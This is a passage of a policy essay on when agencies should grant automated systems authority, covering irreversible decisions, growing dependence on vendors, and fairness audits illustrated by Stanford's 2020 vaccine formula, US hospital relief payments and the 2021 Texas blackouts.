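Even the best fallback cannot undo a decision with permanent effects. Two economics papers from 1974 explain why such decisions need a stricter test. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when its future value is uncertain. An owner who waits can still build if she learns that development is worthwhile, but an owner who builds now cannot restore the area if she learns that preservation was worth more. Waiting therefore has a value beyond the ordinary costs and benefits, even for someone who does not mind risk. Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showed that people who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

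Suppose a health agency has 10,000 doses of vaccine and two regions are equally likely to be the centre of an outbreak. The doses would prevent 100 deaths in the right region and 20 in the wrong one, so sending them now prevents 60 on average. A survey will identify the right region in a week. If the delay did no harm, waiting would prevent all 100 deaths, so the value of waiting would be 40 lives on average compared with sending the doses now.

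Waiting helps only if new information is coming and could change the decision. The argument for waiting also assumes that the agency can learn without acting, which shadow mode allows only in part. To learn the rest, the agency has to act on a small scale, preferably in a way it can undo.

The main objection is that delay can be irreversible too. People who catch the disease during that week cannot become uninfected. If d is the share of the benefit lost through waiting, G and B are the deaths prevented in the right and wrong regions, and p is the chance of choosing correctly now, the agency should wait only if

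(1 − d) × G > p × G + (1 − p) × B

In this example, waiting is better if the delay loses less than 40% of the benefit. If an AI system could pick the right region 80% of the time, acting now would prevent 84 deaths on average, and waiting would be better only if the delay lost less than 16% of the benefit. Evidence that the system performs well therefore reduces the value of waiting, but an overconfident system would lead the agency to act too soon.

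The blackout of August 2003 shows how much harm delay can do on a power grid. The official US-Canadian investigation concluded that, late in the sequence of failures in Ohio, cutting at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have been the only way to prevent the wider collapse. Nobody made that cut, and by 3:46 p.m. it may already have been too late. The collapse cut off about 61,800 megawatts, roughly 40 times as much, and affected some 50 million people.

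Acting early would also have been easier to reverse in that case, since operators could have reconnected most of those customers within hours. An agency should therefore compare the permanent losses from acting and from not acting, rather than assume that inaction is safer. It can often keep its options open, for example by sending vaccine to freezers in both regions before the survey ends.

The agency should require stronger evidence before it lets a system act alone on decisions that remain irreversible. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) similarly argues that claims of trustworthiness should scale with what a system can change and how hard the change is to undo. It adds that tests should check whether an agency can still reverse a wrong action under stress.

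### Dependence that grows with time

Taking the work back also becomes harder the longer a system runs. If a tenth of an agency's planners leave each year and their replacements learn only the new system, 59% of the team will still know the old method after five years and 35% after ten. Other software comes to depend on the new system's output, and the old program stops working with current data. The system's performance record doesn't reflect these changes and may be improving as they happen.

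An agency can lose access to a vendor's system even if the system has never failed or made a mistake. In June 2026, as DeBardeleben recounts, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two AI models made by Anthropic. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it briefly suspended both models for everyone. An agency that had built its planning on one of them would have needed its fallback that day. Many other customers would have needed theirs too, and any that relied on the same consultants or rival supplier would have competed for help.

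Dependence also weakens an agency's position when it negotiates the next contract. If replacing a system would cost $2 million, the vendor can raise its price by almost $400,000 a year for five years before leaving becomes cheaper. The agency can limit this by insisting on data in a standard format, a long notice period and the right to keep running a fixed version on its own computers. A second supplier also helps, unless both build on the same underlying model.

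The old method is an option in Arrow and Fisher's sense, and scrapping it is irreversible. Suppose it costs $100,000 a year to maintain, but rebuilding it in a hurry would cost $3 million. If the chance of needing it in any year is above about 3.3%, keeping it is cheaper, even without counting the harm done while staff rebuild it. An agency should therefore decide separately whether to grant a system authority and whether to dismantle the old method. It can wait to dismantle the old method until the system has come through a severe winter or a real epidemic and staff have shown in a drill that they can manage without that method.

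## Who benefits and who bears the errors

People have to live with a system's decisions until an agency takes the work back. A distributional check measures who receives the benefits and who bears the errors and burdens, to test whether the gains come at the expense of particular groups. The agency also needs a standard of fairness to judge the result, and the common standards conflict with one another.

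### Three standards for one power cut

An agency could choose any of these standards:

- Equal error rates: the system is wrong equally often for every group.
- Equal burdens: every group bears the same amount of harm, whether or not the decisions were right.
- Priority for the vulnerable: people bear less of a harm if it would hurt them more.

Suppose a grid is short of power for 12 hours, and the operator has to keep one of three districts disconnected throughout. The districts have equal populations and use equal amounts of power. District A has the least business activity, so an hour's cut costs firms $100,000 there and $150,000 in B or C. But 300 people in A rely on home medical equipment such as ventilators, compared with 30 each in B and C.

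| Rule | Hours cut in A, B and C | Cost to firms | Person-hours without mains power for medical equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least cost | 12-0-0 | $1.2 million | 3,600 |
| Rotation | 4-4-4 | $1.6 million | 1,440 |
| Medical priority | 2-5-5 | $1.7 million | 900 |

Only rotation meets the equal burdens principle. Of these three options, 2-5-5 best meets the principle of priority for the vulnerable, but 0-6-6 would reduce the last figure to 360. Someone therefore still has to decide how much extra hardship B and C should accept for A's sake.

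Equal error rates is harder to apply because a power cut is not in itself a mistake. Suppose a quarter of the cuts in each affected district turn out to be unnecessary because demand was lower than forecast. The error rate is then the same in all three districts under rotation, medical priority and 10-1-1, so each meets the standard. The standard also gives no reason to object to 12-0-0, because B and C have no cuts to compare with A's. Equal error rates is more useful for decisions with a right answer, such as whether a prescription is dangerous. Even then, it can conflict with equal burdens, as it would have for Eva, which had to test some groups of travellers far more than others to find infections.

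Giving priority to vulnerable people can also leave them worse off than simple rotation if the agency counts hours without power instead of harm. Suppose the medical equipment has batteries that last four hours, and each district has its cut in one block. Everyone's equipment keeps working under rotation, but under 2-5-5, the 60 people in B and C who need the equipment go without it for an hour.

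Engineers can calculate these results, but elected officials or a regulator should choose the standard before the trial. If nobody chooses one, the system will follow whatever target its developers gave it, which is often the lowest cost.

### Stanford's vaccine formula

Choosing the wrong target can do harm even when no machine learning is involved. In December 2020, Stanford Medicine had 5,000 doses for its first round of COVID-19 vaccinations and used a formula to rank its staff. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) reports that employees received scores from 0 to 3.48, and those with the highest came first. According to Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*, employees earned points if they were 65 or older or 25 or younger, and also based on state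 health guidelines and the prevalence of COVID-19 in their job and department.

Only seven of Stanford's 5,000 vaccine doses went to front-line residents and fellows, doctors still in training. Many of its roughly 1,300 residents treated COVID-19 patients every day, while some administrators and senior doctors who worked from home were near the front of the queue.

Most resident doctors were too old to get points for youth and far too young to get points for age. They also got no points for location because they rotated between units and had no assigned "location", according to an email that residents described to Palo Alto Online (*Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations*, 2020). The formula therefore counted a missing location as no exposure, even though these doctors worked in several of the hospital's wards.

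Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, stress that people had written every rule in the algorithm. They argue that Stanford had to choose between preventing deaths and preventing infections, and that the formula seemed meant to prevent deaths. Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard, told them that the basic fault was giving older staff priority without checking whether they were treating COVID-19 patients.

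Better exposure data might not have been enough, though. Suppose a 68-year-old who works from home has a 1% chance of infection that winter and a 1.5% chance of dying if infected. A 29-year-old resident has a 20% chance of infection and a 0.02% chance of dying if infected. On these invented figures, giving a dose to the older person prevents nearly four times as many deaths, but giving it to the resident prevents 20 times as many infections. An infected resident can also pass the virus to patients and leave a ward short of staff. A formula that aimed only to prevent deaths among the people vaccinated could therefore correctly put the resident last and still protect the hospital poorly.

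The chief residents wrote that Stanford's leaders knew of the error on Tuesday 15 December, three days before vaccinations began. The hospital's chief medical officer, Niraj Sehgal, declined to comment on that claim. He said people had mistaken draft lists for final ones and that the hospital began correcting them on Thursday morning. On Friday more than 200 residents and fellows protested.

That evening, Stanford gave out doses first come, first served until they ran out. It then dropped the formula and asked department heads to name the people at highest risk. The new method still considered age and illness but put more weight on where people worked. By Monday night, Stanford had vaccinated more than 600 residents and fellows. It also set up a new committee and a daily dashboard of vaccinations. Faculty members who had been allocated early doses had to wait until all front-line residents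 and fellows had received theirs.

Beam pointed out that a trial run would have exposed the problem, but it would have done so only with the right number of doses. Mary Leonard, the head of paediatrics, said that most residents came within the first 10,000 places and that leaders had not realised almost none came within the first 5,000. A trial with 10,000 doses would have looked reassuring. The people affected might have noticed the problem sooner, but Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021) quotes the reporter Karen Hao as saying that no residents took part in the decision and that staff had no way to give feedback once the formula was in use.

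Sehgal argued that other hospitals used similar variables and that any weighting would put some group lower. That is true, but a hospital can still explain which harm it is trying to prevent. The University of California's hospital in San Francisco put everyone who worked in its COVID-19 units and emergency rooms, from doctors to cleaners, in the same priority group. Just over half of its first 896 doses went to nurses and medical residents.

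### Revenue as a measure of need

A simple rule also caused trouble in distributing American hospital relief. In 2020 Congress provided $178 billion for health-care providers and told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to use the most efficient payment systems practicable. *Enhanced COVID-19 Provider Relief, Hospital Finances, and Care for Medicare Inpatients* (Buxbaum, 2025) reports that nearly every hospital received 2% of its past net revenue.

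Revenue was quick to look up, but it depends on prices as well as patients. In a sample of 952 hospitals and hospital groups, *Association Between COVID-19 Relief Funds and Hospital Characteristics in the US* (Cantor, Qureshi and colleagues, 2021) found average prices of $24,622 for commercially insured patients and $12,411 for those on Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. At those prices, a hospital with 10,000 commercially insured patients would receive about $4.9 million under the 2% rule, while one with 10,000 equally ill Medicaid patients would receive about $2.5 million. Real hospitals treat a mixture, so the gaps are smaller.

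Hospitals also earn less from Black patients because these patients typically receive less treatment for a given diagnosis, Mullainathan explains in *Allocation of CARES Act Funding Across Hospitals in Counties* (2020). He and three other researchers evaluated the relief in *Allocation of COVID-19 Relief Funding to Disproportionately Black Counties* (Kakani, Chandra and colleagues, 2020). According to KVIA, they used projected payments, which they modelled from hospitals' 2015 cost reports.

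Counties with disproportionately large Black populations received $506 per resident under the formula, compared with $380 elsewhere. Among counties with the same funding, however, the researchers found greater health and financial needs in those with larger Black populations. The formula would have passed a distributional check that compared only average payments, and might even have appeared to favour Black communities. The check therefore has to compare groups at the same level of need.

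HHS later added payments based on other criteria, which changed the overall distribution of funds. *Equity and the uneven distribution of federal COVID-19 relief funds* (2021) examined 2,709 hospitals and found mixed results, with more money going to hospitals in communities with a very high share of Black residents. Fierce Healthcare's *COVID-19 relief fund distribution fell short for hospitals* reports that, without the extra payments for treating many COVID-19 patients, such hospitals would have received substantially less than others.

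The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Targeted Provider Relief Funds Allocated to Hospitals Had Some Differences* (2023) examined about $43 billion of these targeted payments. It found that rural areas where more than 15% of residents were Hispanic received about 16% less per person than rural areas where fewer than 5% were. Outside rural areas the gap was 6%. Non-rural areas with more Black residents received more, and payments did not differ meaningfully with poverty. The correlations were weak and do not establish a cause, and the study did not adjust payments for need the way Kakani and colleagues did.

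The clearest harm from the revenue formula is that it sent money to places that needed it less. The evidence that patients suffered as a result is weaker. Buxbaum compared 555 hospitals close to the cut-offs for extra relief and found that the extra money improved their finances, but he detected no change in their spending or care. This result may not apply to hospitals far from the cut-offs or to the original payments.

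A learning system can make the same mistake on a larger scale. Government Technology describes a 2019 study of a widely used health-care algorithm that used past spending to measure illness. It rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients because less money had been spent on them. The researchers estimated that correcting this error would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. More data or a more powerful model would only have made the algorithm's predictions of spending more accurate.

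### Who lost power in Texas

Winter Storm Uri is a harder test because researchers disagree about who suffered most. In February 2021 it left more than 4.5 million customers without power, most of them in Texas. Early on 15 February, as power stations failed in the cold, the grid operator ERCOT ordered utilities to cut off customers. Utilities normally rotate such cuts, but *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts* (Skibell and Lee, 2021) reports that this order was so large that many utilities left the same neighbourhoods dark until the crisis ended.

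According to figures from Austin's utility, 8% of customers in downtown Austin had no power on the morning of 16 February. In two neighbouring postal areas of East Austin, historically home to poorer Black and Hispanic residents, between 62% and 77% had none. But in some wealthy suburbs the share was at least 89%, and across the city there was no statistically significant link between income and power cuts.

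Shah et al. (2023), in *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm*, used satellite images to study the whole state. They compared the brightness of each small area during the storm with its usual brightness, after correcting for cloud, moonlight and snow. Their results closely matched Austin's own figures. In Houston, nearly 89% of the places they marked as dark had a power cut according to ground sensors, but the satellite method missed about a quarter of the places that had one.

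Their estimates of the gap between ethnic groups are smaller than the first estimates from satellite data. UMass Amherst's *Frozen Out* publicised those first estimates soon after the storm as a fourfold difference, and the National Center for Disaster Preparedness's *Disaster Response and Equity* gives the figures behind that claim. A University of Houston survey, which Shah et al. cite, found a much smaller gap.

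| Evidence | Areas or people compared | Share without power |
|---|---|---|
| First satellite estimate | Areas with many minority residents / mainly white areas | 47% / 10–11% |
| Shah et al. | Areas with many minority residents / mainly white areas | 33% / 18–19% |
| Houston survey | Black and Hispanic respondents / white respondents | 72% / 66% |

The survey and the satellites measured different things. A satellite passes once a night, so it is more likely to catch a long power cut than a short one. A survey of whether people lost power counts a two-hour cut the same as a three-day one. If minority households had only slightly more power cuts but much longer ones, both results could be right. The survey also collected answers from individuals, whereas the satellite studies compared areas.

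Part of the gap arose because the storm hit some counties harder than others. The gap shrank when Shah et al. compared areas within the same county. Within counties, the odds of losing power rose by about 1% for each additional percentage point in the minority share of the population. An area with 90% minority residents would have about 2.2 times the odds of one with 10%, other things being equal.

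The share of people without power was between 22% and 24% at every income level, but once the researchers accounted for ethnicity and location, richer areas were more likely to lose power. Wealthy areas with many minority residents fared worst. Other studies have found that poor areas suffer more, or that income makes no difference. Shah et al. do not claim to know the causes, and satellite data cannot show whether a utility ordered a power cut or ice brought down a line.

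### How protecting hospitals moves the burden

One possible cause is that utilities tried to spare circuits supplying hospitals, emergency call centres and other critical facilities, a rule that almost everyone would support. Such a circuit may also supply hundreds of homes, which keep their power too. Alison Silverstein, an energy consultant, told Skibell and Lee that circuits without critical facilities tend to have more low-income residents.

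Suppose two neighbourhoods have ten equal circuits each, and the utility must cut eight of the 20. Seven circuits in the first neighbourhood supply a critical facility, but only one in the second does. The utility has to spare those circuits, which leaves three it can cut in the first neighbourhood and nine in the second. If it chooses among them at random, it will cut on average two circuits in the first neighbourhood (20%) and six in the second (60%). The rule takes no account of income or ethnicity, but it carries forward the effects of whatever determined where the city built its hospitals. In Austin, local officials trace the shortage of critical facilities on the east side to official segregation.

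It is unclear how much this mattered across Texas. Shah et al. found that having a critical facility in an area reduced the chance of a power cut by only about 16%, too little to explain the ethnic gap. In Austin, some postal areas with hospitals still lost power to more than half their customers. The satellite study may underestimate the effect, because several circuits can supply one area and only one may serve the hospital. Detailed circuit maps would settle the question.

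Smaller circuits would reduce the problem, because a utility could keep a hospital supplied without also supplying thousands of homes. Smart meters could in principle disconnect homes individually, but Joshua Rhodes, a grid researcher, said at the time that the systems behind them could handle only a couple of thousand requests a day, when the crisis needed millions. A better program for choosing circuits could not remove these limits of the wires and meters.

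### The price of a fairer power cut

Within those limits, engineers can add a fairness rule to the software that plans load shedding. A simple version limits the largest cut to a multiple of the average:

largest cut ≤ γ × average cut

In the example with three districts, the average is four hours. If γ is 3, the rule allows even 12-0-0. At 1.25 it allows 2-5-5, and at 1 it allows only 4-4-4. *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding* (2024) uses a parameter that also makes cuts fairer as it gets smaller. A second limit in that paper reduces the link between the cuts and chosen features of each location. An agency would have to choose those features carefully, because including the number of people on medical equipment could rule out the extra protection for District A.

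*Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024) instead uses a version of the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. On the usual scale, where 0 means complete equality, 12-0-0 scores 0.67, 2-5-5 scores 0.17 and 4-4-4 scores 0. The coefficient measures how unequal the split is, not whether the inequality serves a good purpose, so 5-2-5 also scores 0.17, even though it moves the extra protection from the district with 300 people on medical equipment to one with 30.

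In that paper's case studies, the fairer plans spread the risk across the grid but might slightly increase the total power cut. *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) uses an adjustable limit that lets engineers measure this increase at each level of fairness, and applies it to a network damaged by an extreme event.

Whether sharing cuts among districts means cutting more power depends on the kind of emergency. If the grid as a whole is short of 100 megawatts, cutting 100 megawatts anywhere will do, so rotating the cuts among districts doesn't reduce the total power served, although it may cost firms more. If a single line is overloaded, location matters. Suppose the operator must reduce the flow on a line by 60 megawatts, and each megawatt cut in District A reduces the flow by one megawatt, while each megawatt cut in District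 B reduces it by only half a megawatt. Cutting only A takes 60 megawatts. Equal cuts take 40 in each district, or 80 in total, a third more. An operator might reasonably accept unequal cuts for an hour when a line is overloaded and make up for them by sparing A in the next shortage.

Utilities turn off power lines in dry, windy weather to keep them from starting wildfires. The same communities can lose power several times in a season, so fairness over time is particularly important. Kody, West and Molzahn (2022), in *Sharing the Load*, simulated the 2021 fire season on a test network with Californian demand and real fire-risk forecasts. Different combinations of lines could reduce the risk by about the same amount while cutting off different communities. By taking earlier shutoffs into account, their method distributed outages considerably more fairly, with little effect on the network's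 overall performance. These results come from models, and fairer shutoffs could reduce performance more on a real grid.

### What the check should contain

An agency should check how benefits and errors are distributed across groups before it extends a system's authority, and repeat the check afterwards with the same groups and measures. The table gives an invented example in which an agency is considering whether to let software that plans load shedding act after approval instead of only advising.

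| Part | Before the expansion | After the expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Districts, income bands, ethnic make-up of areas, people on medical equipment | The same |
| Measures | Hours cut per household, share of cuts that were unnecessary, hours beyond battery life | The same, from meter records |
| Minimum sample | 1,000 varied simulated shortages | Every real cut, with a review every six months |
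| Who sees the results | Outside auditor, head of the agency, a panel of residents | The same people, and the public in summary |
| What halts expansion | A group bears over 1.25 times the average hours without a reason approved in advance, or does worse than under the current rule | The same, or any cut that outlasts a medical battery. Operators return to rotation |

Software should be compared with the current rule because that rule may already be unfair. If the current rule leaves 8% of one area and 77% of another without power, software that changes those figures to 30% and 50% is an improvement, even though it fails a strict test of equality. The agency could then use the software as an adviser while working on the remaining gap, but should not extend the software's authority further until it passes the test.

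The panel of residents should include people likely to bear the burden. Front-line doctors could have spotted the fault in Stanford's ranking within minutes. An auditor might not have known that medical residents lack an assigned location. The panel can advise on which groups and harms to measure, while the auditor checks the calculations.

For decisions that can be right or wrong, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly

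n = 7.84 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' error rates. The 7.84 gives the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect that one group has an error rate of 10% and another 5%, the agency needs about 430 cases in each. With 50 in each, it would miss the difference about five times in six.

An agency that halts expansion only after finding a statistically significant gap has a reason to collect too little data. It should treat an undersized sample as a failed check. A power cut that affects 10,000 homes counts as little more than one case, so real load shedding may take years to provide enough evidence. Until then, the check will depend mostly on simulation.

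### Missing data, small groups and the law

Agencies often lack the data for even a simple check. Three large Texas utilities had no neighbourhood-level figures or would not release them, so researchers used satellite data instead. In Harris County, which includes most of Houston, *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm* had to infer power cuts from data on people's activity. The HHS inspector general could not check the general relief payments because HHS had paid them to parent companies and had no figures for individual hospitals. An agency can avoid this by making suitable records a condition of granting authority.

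Utilities know where their customers live but usually not their ethnicity or income. An auditor can match addresses to census areas, but this assigns every household its area's average, which may hide differences between neighbours. Registers of people on medical equipment are more precise, but they leave out anyone who has not signed up. The auditor should estimate how many people the registers leave out, because a rule that protects only registered patients could shift power cuts onto unregistered ones.

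Such records are sensitive because a list of homes with ventilators reveals who is seriously ill. The auditor could match the data on a secure computer and publish only totals. Statisticians normally withhold very small totals so that readers cannot identify individuals, but this can hide harm to a small group. The auditor and the panel should therefore see a fuller version of the results under a duty of confidentiality.

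Errors are also harder to measure for small groups because they produce few cases. The inspector general found differences for some small groups but left those findings out of the main conclusions because the groups made up so little of the population. If a group accounts for 2% of cases, an agency needs about 21,500 cases to get 430 from that group, which takes nearly six years at ten decisions a day. The agency can combine several years of data, test the system on invented cases, or have someone review every decision that affects the group. The last option is often the best because a small group produces few decisions to review.

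The law may limit what an agency can do about a gap it finds. American courts are very sceptical of public bodies that treat people differently because of their race, so a rule that spared a district because of its residents' ethnicity would probably not survive a challenge. Measuring results by ethnicity is easier to defend, because it does not by itself change how the agency treats anyone. In Europe, data-protection law restricts the use of ethnic and health data, but the EU AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Act nonetheless exempts grid operators from the fundamental-rights assessment.

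The check is still necessary when a system's inputs leave out ethnicity. Neither the rule that spared critical circuits nor the formula that based relief on revenue used it. When a check finds a gap, the agency can usually act on the cause rather than on ethnicity. It could divide a circuit, give priority to homes with medical equipment, or base payments on the number of seriously ill patients.

### Fairness in an emergency

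The most practical objection to fairness rules is that they waste time when delay can kill. Cantor and colleagues point out that a more careful relief formula, based on hospitals' assets or profit margins, would probably have delayed payments, because the necessary cost reports were two years behind. This was a serious concern because hospitals feared running out of money within weeks.

But a better measure was sometimes available quickly. HHS based its first extra payments to hard-hit hospitals on the number of COVID-19 patients they had admitted by 10 April 2020. It could also have paid out part of the general relief immediately, based on revenue, and held back the rest until it had checked who was receiving too little. At Stanford, if the chief residents are right, leaders had three days to correct a list that anyone could have checked in an hour. Checking first is especially worthwhile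 for vaccines because an injected dose cannot be reallocated.

Some decisions on a grid must be made immediately. The utility has to choose the circuits for automatic load shedding beforehand, but it can change the list each season to share the risk. For slower shortages, *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding* trains a model to predict which limits will matter, so the software can solve a smaller problem and produce a fair plan in real time. If even that takes too long, the operator can cut whatever circuits will save the grid and begin rotating the outages within the hour.
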